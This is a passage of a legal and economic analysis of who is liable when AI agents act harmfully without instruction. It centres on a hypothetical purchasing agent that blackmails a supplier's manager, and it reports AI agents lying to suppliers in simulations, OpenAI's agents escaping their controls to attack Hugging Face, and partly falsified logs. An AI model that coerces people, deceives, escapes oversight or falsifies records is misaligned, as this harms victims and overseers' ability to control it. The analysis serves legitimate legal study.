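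A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The company need not have authorised the crime. According to the official notes quoted in Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes*, the act only has to be of a type that someone in that position would ordinarily carry out.

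The purchasing director may well qualify as a senior manager, at least if purchasing is a substantial part of the manufacturer's business. If she told the AI agent to blackmail the sales manager, she and the manufacturer would both be guilty. Good controls would not give the manufacturer a defence, and the prosecution would not have to prove that she meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could even be guilty of fraud when a senior manager has stolen from it.

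But section 250 applies only if a senior manager commits an offence, and in the original example the purchasing director committed none. The AI agent cannot be a senior manager, because a senior manager must be an "individual", which in an English statute means a human being. This would be so even if the agent ran all of the manufacturer's purchasing, which might amount to organising a substantial part of the business. The section would matter more for an offence that requires only recklessness. If the purchasing director ignored a bad test result, she and the manufacturer might then both be guilty.

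### Failing to prevent fraud

Parliament made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery in 2010, and did the same for helping others evade tax in 2017. The company is guilty if someone acting for it commits the crime, unless it proves that it had proper procedures to prevent this. Section 199 of the 2023 Act extended the approach to fraud, with effect from 1 September 2025 according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024). The punishment is a fine.

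The offence applies only to large organisations. A company counts as large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. Ministers can change or abolish these limits. They suit AI poorly, because a company with five employees can give an AI agent the same permissions as a company with 5,000 can.

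The fraudster must be a person "associated" with the company. This covers employees, agents and subsidiaries, and anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. Courts must consider all the circumstances, not just the formal relationship. In ordinary English, an AI purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers performs services on the manufacturer's behalf. But the associate must be a person, and AI systems have no legal personality under current law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) warned of "liability gaps" in which no human or company is liable for what an AI system does, Legal Cheek reports.

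Even if a court stretched the word "person" to include software, it would still have to find that the software had been dishonest, because the associate must commit a fraud offence.

The offence must also be on a list in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. The list covers the main fraud offences, false accounting, false statements by company directors, fraudulent trading and cheating the public revenue, with some equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It does not include blackmail. Ministers can add an offence only if it is one of dishonesty, is similar in character to the original entries or is one of three money-laundering offences. Blackmail does not require dishonesty, since a blackmailer can be truthful about an affair and about whom he will tell. A minister might argue that blackmail is similar because it also aims at gain or loss, but it relies on menaces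 and the listed crimes mostly rely on deception, so Parliament would probably have to pass a new Act to add it.

The associate must intend to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client whom the associate serves on the company's behalf. The company does not have to gain anything. A human buyer who lied to get lower prices would meet this condition, but an IT manager who lied to save his own job might not.

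Once the prosecution has proved all this, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had the prevention procedures one could reasonably expect in the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The company has to show only that this is more likely than not, whereas the prosecution must prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that any manager knew about the fraud.

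In the purchasing example, a court would never reach the defence, because nobody at the manufacturer committed the underlying offence. As the law firm Dentons explains, poor systems are not a crime by themselves, and a company is liable only if an associated person commits that offence. The defence would otherwise suit the example well, because it would make the court examine how the manufacturer tested the AI agent, what mail it could read and who checked its messages.

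### When a human approves the AI's work

An AI agent's actions can still contribute to a company's conviction if a human is involved. *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a listed company that uses AI to draft its half-year announcement. The draft describes a project as a profitable contract, although nobody has signed it yet. The finance director knows this but approves the draft to raise the share price, assuming that the company can blame the software if anyone complains.

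A manager employed by the company is an associated person. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, but he need only know that the statement might be untrue or misleading. According to WilmerHale's analysis, he may have that knowledge if he understands that AI systems make mistakes, sees a real risk of one and chooses not to check. His training on the limits of AI would then be evidence against him. If he committed fraud, the company would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

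The same could happen at the manufacturer. In the vending simulations, AI agents lied to suppliers about rival offers. Suppose the manufacturer's AI purchasing agent drafted such a lie and a clerk approved it, suspecting it was false but pleased with the saving. The clerk may have committed fraud to benefit the manufacturer, in which case section 199 would apply. If the AI agent sent the same message without approval, section 199 probably would not apply. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes a similar scenario from the Law Commission, in which an AI system writes to investors and no human checks each statement. The Commission thought criminal liability would be difficult to establish.

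A careful reviewer protects both the supplier and the manufacturer, but a half-hearted one may have the guilty mind that the prosecution must prove. A company that doubts its reviewers therefore has an incentive to remove them, which could reduce its risk of liability under section 199 but would let more false statements reach suppliers.

WilmerHale recommends that companies record where they use AI, make a senior manager accountable for risky uses and train the people who approve its output. It also recommends that reviewers check drafts against the original documents, and that companies keep the prompts and drafts, test their controls against realistic failures and review those controls when the model changes. Lawyers designed these steps to prevent false statements, but a reviewer who read the purchasing agent's outgoing emails would also have seen the threat.

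### Rules that look beyond one guilty employee

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to create a culture that required people to obey the law. An employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the conduct. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices in the whole company or just the relevant part of it.

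A manufacturer that rewarded savings and dismissed reports of threats might have such a culture. The prosecution would still lack an employee who made the threat, and blackmail in Australia falls mostly under state law, which Part 2.5 does not govern. For crimes of negligence, the Code also lets courts judge a company's conduct as a whole, including its failure to get information to the right people. This fits the manufacturer with four unconnected warnings, but blackmail is not a crime of negligence.

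Krook suggests a way to deal with the missing employee. In *Productivity Partners*, a civil consumer-protection case from 2024, judges in Australia's highest court reasoned that the actions of "automated processes" can count as a company's own if they arise out of a system that senior people authorised. Krook would use this reasoning to find an AI developer reckless if it had poor safety standards and did little testing, but accepts that the law would have to change first. The manufacturer's lawyers would reply that the company had authorised a system to negotiate prices, not to make threats. The main dispute would probably be whether a threat "arises out of" such a system.

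In Canada, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code covers crimes of negligence. The prosecution can combine the conduct of several employees, agents or contractors, but must also prove that the responsible senior officer fell markedly below the standard of care needed to prevent the offence. A purchasing director who ignored the test results might well have done so. But extortion requires intent, so it falls under section 22.2. That section applies only if a senior officer shares the intent, or knows that someone in the organisation is committing the offence and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it.

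Dutch courts can attribute conduct to a company if that is reasonable in the circumstances. One factor is whether the company could control the conduct and accepted it, or accepted similar conduct in the past. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct can count as acceptance. This fits AI agents better than most rules do, because control and acceptance are facts about the company. The manufacturer could have switched the AI agent off, and leaving it connected after a test in which it made many threats looks like acceptance. The prosecution would still have to prove an aim of unlawful gain, which the Dutch offence of blackmail requires, and accepting a risk of threats does not by itself prove that aim.

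In Singapore, a Penal Code review committee in 2018 and a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law in 2021 discussed offences for rashly or negligently making or using computer programs that cause harm. Such an offence would fit the purchasing director who ignored her test results, and possibly the one who never ran a test. It would cover the email only if the legislature included harm to reputation, property or peace of mind.

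Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the sales manager sued in California, the manufacturer could still dispute foreseeability or causation, but it could not use the AI's autonomy as a defense. A similar bar would achieve little in a criminal trial, because the manufacturer's best argument would be that the prosecution has not proved anyone's intent, and it could argue that without mentioning autonomy.

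American federal law already punishes some failures to take precautions. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) gives the example of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, the failure behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The crime is the bank's own failure, so prosecutors do not have to attribute a money launderer's intention to the bank. This offence works because Congress had already required banks to run such programmes. The manufacturer has no comparable duty to run a safety programme for its purchasing agent. If it had such a duty and deliberately ignored it, the manufacturer could be guilty before the agent threatened anybody.

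### An offence of failing to prevent harm by AI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, proposed adapting section 199 to AI systems. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. It would not have to prove that the system, or anyone else, knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

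Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's employed algorithm because a company's precautions would affect its guilt and nobody would have to find a state of mind behind the AI system's conduct. Prosecutors also would not need to fit that conduct into an existing crime. In the purchasing example, they would not have to decide whether a discount is property or whether the email was a demand with menaces.

As Slabe words it, though, the offence would not cover the manufacturer. The defendant must have developed *and* deployed the AI system, and the manufacturer only rented a model. The developer would be covered, because "deployed" includes releasing a system to the public. It would then have to defend its precautions over an email to a supplier it had never heard of, while the manufacturer, which connected the mailbox, could not be charged with the offence. The wording works for AI laboratories, which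 Slabe has in mind. A legislature that wanted to reach ordinary deployers could change "and" to "or", but it would then need to explain what each company had to prevent, since the developer can train a model not to make threats and the manufacturer can keep private emails away from it.

The harm requirement also fits coercion poorly. If the sales manager ignored the email, the blackmail might still be complete under English law, but the harm might be too small for Slabe's offence. If he gave in, the supplier's loss would be measurable, but the manager's fear and humiliation would be hard to measure against a threshold. A legislature could solve this by counting a serious threat as harm in itself.

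Slabe describes the proposal as, in substance, a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it was careful. The argument for placing this burden on the company is that it holds the evidence. An outsider would struggle to find out how the manufacturer had tested its AI agent, as METR's investigators found even with access to OpenAI's offices. The drawback is that jurors who thought it equally likely that the manufacturer had and had not taken reasonable care would have to convict. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* to show that such a structure has precedent in American law, but in *Park* the final burden of proof stayed with the government.

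Slabe also thinks that a responsible AI laboratory would have little to worry about. That is probably true if the laboratory can cite recognised standards, but it is less certain for a manufacturer using a new kind of software, because a court would judge its precautions after they had failed. A jury might find the purchasing director's filter and 100 clean tests reasonable, or might decide that she should have run 1,000. Official guidance could reduce this uncertainty. The 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on preventing fraud, and a similar duty would make sense for AI agents.

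### Strict liability and the careful deployer

Krook's strict liability for common-knowledge risks would give the user of an AI agent no such defence. It is based on the Animals Act 1971, an English civil statute that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does. The user would be the keeper, and the AI agent would count as dangerous if, for example, it had known criminal tendencies or lacked safeguards.

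Liability would depend largely on who has to know about the danger. If the user must know, as Krook's discussion of the Animals Act suggests, a manufacturer that had tested its AI agent and seen threats would be liable, but one that had never tested it would not, so the rule would punish testing. If common knowledge is enough, both would be liable. But a court would then have to decide what was commonly known, which would be harder for a newer model with perfect scores on the blackmail tests than for one with a published record of blackmail. Krook concedes that this question would probably bring foreseeability back in practice.

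Krook considers holding developers strictly liable for systemic risks, meaning harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures, and compares developers with chemical manufacturers whose products leak into waterways. One blackmail email is far too small to count as a systemic risk, but a model that threatened people in thousands of companies might.

Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* rejects strict criminal liability for companies that use AI. Weigend accepts that a company may deserve punishment when its own poor organisation let a robot cause harm, and adopts Diamantis's condition that the company both control the robot and benefit from its work. Weigend also requires proof that the company was at least negligent in designing, programming, testing or supervising the robot. Austrian law already has a partly similar rule for human employees, under which a company can be liable if management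 could have prevented an employee's crime, or made it much more difficult, by taking proper care.

The rules treat a careful deployer very differently:

| Rule | What the prosecution must prove | Who must prove care or its absence | Result for a careful deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 250 | A senior manager committed the offence | Nobody | Guilty if the senior manager is guilty |
| Section 199 | An associated person committed a listed fraud to benefit the company or its client | The company | Not guilty if it proves reasonable procedures |
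| Slabe's offence | An AI system caused enough harm, and the company developed and deployed it | The company | Not guilty if it proves reasonable precautions |
| Krook's rule for users | An AI agent caused harm through a risk that was common knowledge | Nobody | Guilty |
| Weigend's proposal | The company controlled the AI, benefited from it and was negligent | The prosecution | Not guilty |
| Strict liability without a defence | The company's AI agent caused the harm | Nobody | Guilty |

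Strict liability without any defence has advantages. Trials would be short, because nobody would have to argue about testing methods or monitoring software. A company could not escape liability by producing a compliance manual that its staff ignored. It would also have a reason to ask whether it should use an AI agent at all, a question that a court assessing "reasonable precautions" might never consider.

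The main objection, which Slabe makes, is that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. A large manufacturer could take every sensible precaution and still expect a conviction, because even a very low rate of threats adds up over thousands of negotiations. If convicted of blackmail, it would carry the same label as a company that had ordered the threat.

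Slabe and Weigend also worry that strict criminal liability would discourage useful AI. As an alternative, Weigend mentions accepting some risk and compensating victims through insurance. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil claims against developers, where compensation is a main aim, and would allow it for narrow regulatory duties such as reporting on time. Under such a duty, a regulator could fine the manufacturer for not reporting the purchasing agent's threat, no matter how carefully the company had tested the agent.

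## What prosecutors and regulators have done

Prosecutors had to decide whom to charge for a machine's behaviour long before companies gave AI agents access to their email. Swiss prosecutors charged nobody in one case, while American prosecutors in another charged the person closest to the machine. American authorities have faced the question again since the intrusions of summer 2026, and have so far responded mostly with subpoenas and civil lawsuits.

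### A shopping program and a self-driving car

In October 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik exhibited a program called Random Darknet Shopper at a gallery in St Gallen, Switzerland. The program could spend up to $100 in bitcoin each week. It picked items at random from an online black market and had them posted to the gallery. Its purchases included counterfeit jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills. The public prosecutor seized the exhibits in January 2015, just after the show closed, and returned everything except the pills about three months later. The artists say the prosecutor cleared them because the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs.

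This decision does not clear people of responsibility for what a program buys, because a person needs a justification only for something that would otherwise be an offence. The artists had also acted themselves, by keeping and displaying the pills. Intention is broader in Swiss law than in American law, since it includes regarding an offence as possible and accepting that it may happen. Artists who send a random shopper to a market full of drugs come close to that. By the same standard, the purchasing director who read the red-team report and connected the mailbox anyway would face a greater risk of liability than she does in the United States, and she could not use art as a justification.

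The American case is the Uber crash of 2018. On the night of 18 March, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. A year later, the county attorney who reviewed the case declined to charge the company and gave hardly any reasons. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years' probation.

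The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, found that Vasquez's distraction was the immediate cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers badly. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. A prosecutor could have used all of this in a negligence case against the company, but the county attorney did not explain in the announcement why it was not enough.

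Nobody was responsible for checking the emails that the manufacturer's purchasing agent sent. If a clerk had had that job and had watched television instead, her position would have been much like Vasquez's. Arizona could charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, but prosecutors could not have charged the clerk with negligent blackmail because no such offence exists.

### The federal position

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In section 4 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), he directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. The section names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer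 crime and wire fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the directive as an ongoing task without a deadline.

Someone who uses a tool *to* do something normally means to do it. OpenAI used AI, and the AI broke into a computer, but OpenAI did not use it in order to break into Hugging Face. The order's example, "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", also implies intent. In any case, a president can decide which crimes prosecutors pursue first but cannot change the elements of those crimes.

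The purchasing agent had permission to read the mail archive, so its email is not extortion by computer and also falls outside section 4.

FBI director Kash Patel discussed rogue agents at a congressional hearing in September. According to Tucker, he said the bureau needed to pursue people who had created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and thought it would be wrong to punish someone who had built a model lawfully if a criminal then altered and distributed it. Neither description fits OpenAI's agents or the purchasing agent, because nobody built them for crime and no criminal tampered with them. Patel's answer suggests that an uninstructed act would not be a high priority for him, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks the law allows, because he was talking about how the FBI should use its resources.

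Todd Blanche, who helped set the Justice Department's policy on charging companies in 2025 and has since become Attorney General, said that the department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". His statement does not rule out a case against a deployer, but it leaves open the difficult question of whether anyone has violated the law when an AI agent coerces someone without being told to.

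Former officials disagree about whether a prosecution would be possible. Michael Zweiback, who thinks the Justice Department has statutes for companies that test their agents recklessly, told Tucker that if an agent escaped and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and points to a passage in the department's charging policy that requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would have been hard to prove about anyone at OpenAI when the agents attacked Hugging Face, unless someone at the company was watching.

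Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks this defence gets weaker every time an agent breaks out, because only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do such a thing. He is right that later companies knew about the danger in general. But the charging policy requires awareness of the facts behind a particular intrusion, and a company that knows its agents sometimes hack strangers may not know that one of them is doing so now. Kajunju's argument is therefore better suited to proving recklessness than knowledge.

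Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that accounts of the attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". His comparison restates the idea of the employed algorithm. It is a strong argument that the conduct was serious and a good reason for Congress to consider a new offence, but a judge could not treat an AI agent as an employee without changing the law.

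### The task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's new term for AI. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). Blanche set it up in a memorandum of 13 October, which Sidley describes in *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026). The task force targets foreign states and the hackers they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud.

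All of these targets are people or groups who want to do something illegal. On the day of the announcement, federal prosecutors in New York also charged three foreign nationals, accusing them of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. That case concerns the defendants' own intent, so prosecutors do not need to show that the software intended anything.

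The task force could still affect a case like the purchasing agent's. Under the memorandum, it can ask prosecutors' offices to notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle. A local federal prosecutor who wanted to test the employed algorithm theory in court would probably have to tell officials in Washington first, and they could discourage or support the case.

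The Department of Justice (2026) then issued guidance on 3 December, with a statement from Blanche that AI can introduce new ways of committing crimes. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under this guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not create criminal liability by itself. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. This is about as close as the department has come to answering the question directly, and it favours the manufacturer on the facts of the original example. It is less favourable to the purchasing director who told her safety team not to send her the test results. Like the 2025 charging policy, the guidance does not bind state prosecutors or later administrations.

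### A criminal investigation in Florida

As of early December 2026, no American prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal charge over something an AI agent did without being told to, and no federal criminal investigation of such an act appears to be public. The FBI had announced no such investigation by late September, according to Tucker. Investigators often work in secret, so an undisclosed investigation may exist.

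In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The investigation concerns what ChatGPT told the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to get media attention.

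The theory depends on a Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier says that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. Like Ohm, he imagines a person in the AI's place. But he concedes that ChatGPT is not a person, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports his view that prosecutors must still find out whether the corporation is culpable.

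Even Uthmeier, an unusually aggressive prosecutor, is therefore looking for a state of mind in somebody at OpenAI. His investigators demanded the company's policies on threats by users, its organisational charts and lists of employees who worked on ChatGPT. According to States Newsroom (2026), they wanted to know who had designed and enforced the policies, to help establish what people knew. In September Uthmeier was still asking how aware executives had been and what "intentionality" lay behind the design.

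Florida prosecutors can try to connect the company to a human's alleged crime. The purchasing example involves no such crime, so the manufacturer could not be guilty on this theory.

Uthmeier also wants a law that would make companies criminally liable if an AI product they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The law would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The manufacturer controlled only the deployment and perhaps some of the safety settings, so the law might not cover it if a company must control all four. As of September, nobody had drafted the bill, and the legislature's next regular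 session begins in March 2027.

### California's lawsuit and other civil actions

The most developed case over an act that an AI was not told to carry out is a civil suit. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

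California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, which Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* as putting the public, institutions and critical infrastructure at risk.

Much of the suit is about what OpenAI knew and what it disclosed. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly missed obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI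 over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's description of the attack as "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state's case concerns decisions that humans made, such as removing protections from models during tests and telling the public that OpenAI was careful. The state therefore does not need to prove that OpenAI intended the attack, or that the agents intended anything. The purchasing director made a similar kind of decision when she connected the mailbox. But the manufacturer never advertised its agent as safe, so the deception claims would be of little use against it. A regulator would have to argue that letting an agent with access to private emails write to suppliers unsupervised is itself an unfair business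 practice.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the alleged nuisance, return any money or property it obtained improperly and give up the resulting profits. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would total $400,000 if the judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted separately. The total could be much larger if every misleading statement to a customer counted. On the narrowest view, the manufacturer would pay $2,500 for a single blackmail email, and a court order restricting its use of AI agents would matter far more.

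Other states acted earlier. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. The records included notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition joined by Pennsylvania's attorney general believes OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

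Florida has made the most far-reaching request. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the risks of ChatGPT. In September it asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A civil court can try to prevent another intrusion while the case is still going on, instead of punishing the company for an earlier one as a criminal court can.

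Some of the experts Johnson interviewed think the Federal Trade Commission could treat unauthorised hacks by AI agents as unfair or deceptive trade practices. The commission's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, which would make it hard for a company to blame its agent for a hack. That would help the commission in a consumer protection case, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the company had a guilty mind.

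In October the White House introduced a mandate to report AI incidents. Reporting duties are easier to enforce than laws against coercion, because an investigator only has to show that a reportable incident happened and that the company didn't report it. The bank that failed to report cash withdrawals was convicted of breaking such a duty, although prosecutors in that case also had to prove that the failure was wilful.

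Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed their agents' intrusions. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A manufacturer that rents a model would not normally count as a provider, so it would not normally face these fines, even if it had carelessly connected the model to its mailbox.

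### Why civil cases come first

A civil claimant usually has to show only that its case is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence made it 70% likely that the purchasing director had seen the red-team report, a civil court could find that she had, but a criminal jury should not. This difference matters especially for AI agents because the logs may be incomplete or, as at OpenAI, partly falsified.

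The requirements for a civil claim are also easier to meet. California's Unfair Competition Law does not require intent, and a supplier suing for negligence would need to prove only carelessness and a resulting loss. Neither claim would require a court to decide whether an AI agent can intend to extort money or whose intention counts as the manufacturer's. Attorneys general can use civil subpoenas to get internal documents before they have enough evidence for a criminal charge.

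Victims often prefer a private settlement. Herzberg's relatives settled with Uber long before prosecutors decided whom to charge. A settlement does not prevent a prosecution, but it reduces the pressure for one and usually means that no civil court rules on who was at fault. The sales manager would have an even stronger reason to settle, since a trial for blackmail would probably make his affair public. Prosecutors would not need his agreement to go ahead, but they would struggle to prove the case if he did not give evidence.

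For these reasons, the lack of criminal charges is weak evidence about how a criminal court would rule. Prosecutors may believe, as Bailey does, that the law does not cover uninstructed acts. They may instead believe that it does but lack proof of what anyone knew, or they may be following an administration that wants companies to adopt AI quickly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. Criminal courts have not rejected the employed algorithm or any other theory of liability, because they have not heard such a case.

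It is also early for charges over the attack on Hugging Face, which was less than five months old at the beginning of December. Arizona indicted Vasquez almost two and a half years after the crash. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so prosecutors could generally bring charges until July 2031, by which time a different president will be in office and policy may have changed.

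A victory for California would not settle the question of criminal liability either, because the judge could find OpenAI's practices unfair without deciding whether anyone there knew that an attack was under way. OpenAI's internal documents might matter more to a prosecutor than the judgment. If a message showed that a manager had watched the agents leave their test environment and let them continue, the prosecutor would have a person whose state of mind a jury could examine.

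## Economic models of testing, monitoring and permissions

A deployer chooses an AI agent's tests, monitoring and permissions long before any prosecution. Economists study these choices by asking how much each precaution is worth to a deployer who might be fined. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) traces this approach to Gary Becker, who in the late 1960s began treating offenders as people who weigh the expected costs of a crime against its benefits.

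A deployer can do a similar sum for a crime that it does not want:

expected fine = p × q × F

Here p is the chance of a coercive act during the year, q is the chance that the authorities detect it, and F is the fine. A deployer that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the resulting reduction in the expected fine. For society, the precaution is worth having if it costs less than the harm it prevents. A good liability rule leads the deployer to pay for exactly the precautions that are worth having for society.

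### Three precautions and a $10 million fine

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent now negotiates contracts so large that one coercive act would do $10 million of harm. The chance of such an act is 2% a year, the authorities find out in 20% of cases, and the fine is a flat $10 million. The manufacturer could take any of three precautions:

- Testing the AI agent and fixing what the tests reveal costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance of a coercive act to 0.5%.
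- Monitoring costs $40,000. An employee reads the agent's emails the day after it sends them, which is too late to stop a threat but early enough to halve the harm. The employee's records raise the chance that the authorities find out to 80%.
- Narrower permissions cut the chance to 0.1%. The agent loses access to the old emails, which had helped it negotiate, so the manufacturer forgoes $30,000 of profit.

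The figures are invented. The table gives the yearly cost of each precaution on its own. The last column is the precaution's cost plus the expected harm. It leaves out the fine because the fine only moves money from the manufacturer to the state.

| Precaution | Its cost | Expected harm | Expected fine | Manufacturer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
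| Testing | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Monitoring | $40,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Narrower permissions | $30,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 | $40,000 |

All three precautions would benefit society by more than they cost, but only narrower permissions would save the manufacturer money, since it would spend $30,000 to avoid $38,000 in expected fines. Testing would cost it $50,000 and save it only $30,000, and monitoring would quadruple its expected fine.

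The result for permissions is sensitive to how often the authorities find out. If they found out in only 15% of cases, the manufacturer would no longer narrow permissions, because doing so would save only $28,500. Testing would pay for itself only if they found out in at least a third of cases. Even 20% may be optimistic, since blackmail victims tend to keep quiet.

The model also assumes the manufacturer knows all these probabilities, can pay the fine, and suffers no other loss, such as damages or departing customers. It assumes the manufacturer gains nothing from a threat, which is wrong for the email about prices. If each coercive act brought in $1 million that the manufacturer could keep, narrower permissions would cost it another $19,000 a year in lost gains, so the manufacturer would leave the mailbox open.

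### Why a larger fine does not fix monitoring

A larger fine would only partly remedy this. If the authorities discover one act in five, a fine of $50 million, five times the harm, makes the expected fine equal to the expected harm. The manufacturer's total then matches society's with no precautions ($200,000), with testing ($100,000) and with narrower permissions ($40,000), but its total with monitoring rises to $840,000.

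The law professor Jennifer Arlen identified this problem for human employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She and Reinier Kraakman developed it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which distinguishes preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without changing the chance that the company gets caught. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance that wrongdoers face punishment. Under strict liability, where a company pays whenever an employee does wrong, policing both helps and hurts the company. It deters some employees, but it also helps the government discover the offences that still happen, because the government can subpoena the company's records.

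Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of discovering each offence. The company therefore expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of discovery rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but costs the company an extra half a fine on average, and raising the fine increases that loss.

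The problem is probably worse with AI agents. A broker who knows his firm records his calls may behave better because he could lose his job or go to prison. An AI agent has no job or liberty to lose, so monitoring that only records its behaviour may deter very little. In the manufacturer's case, it deters nothing and only produces extra evidence.

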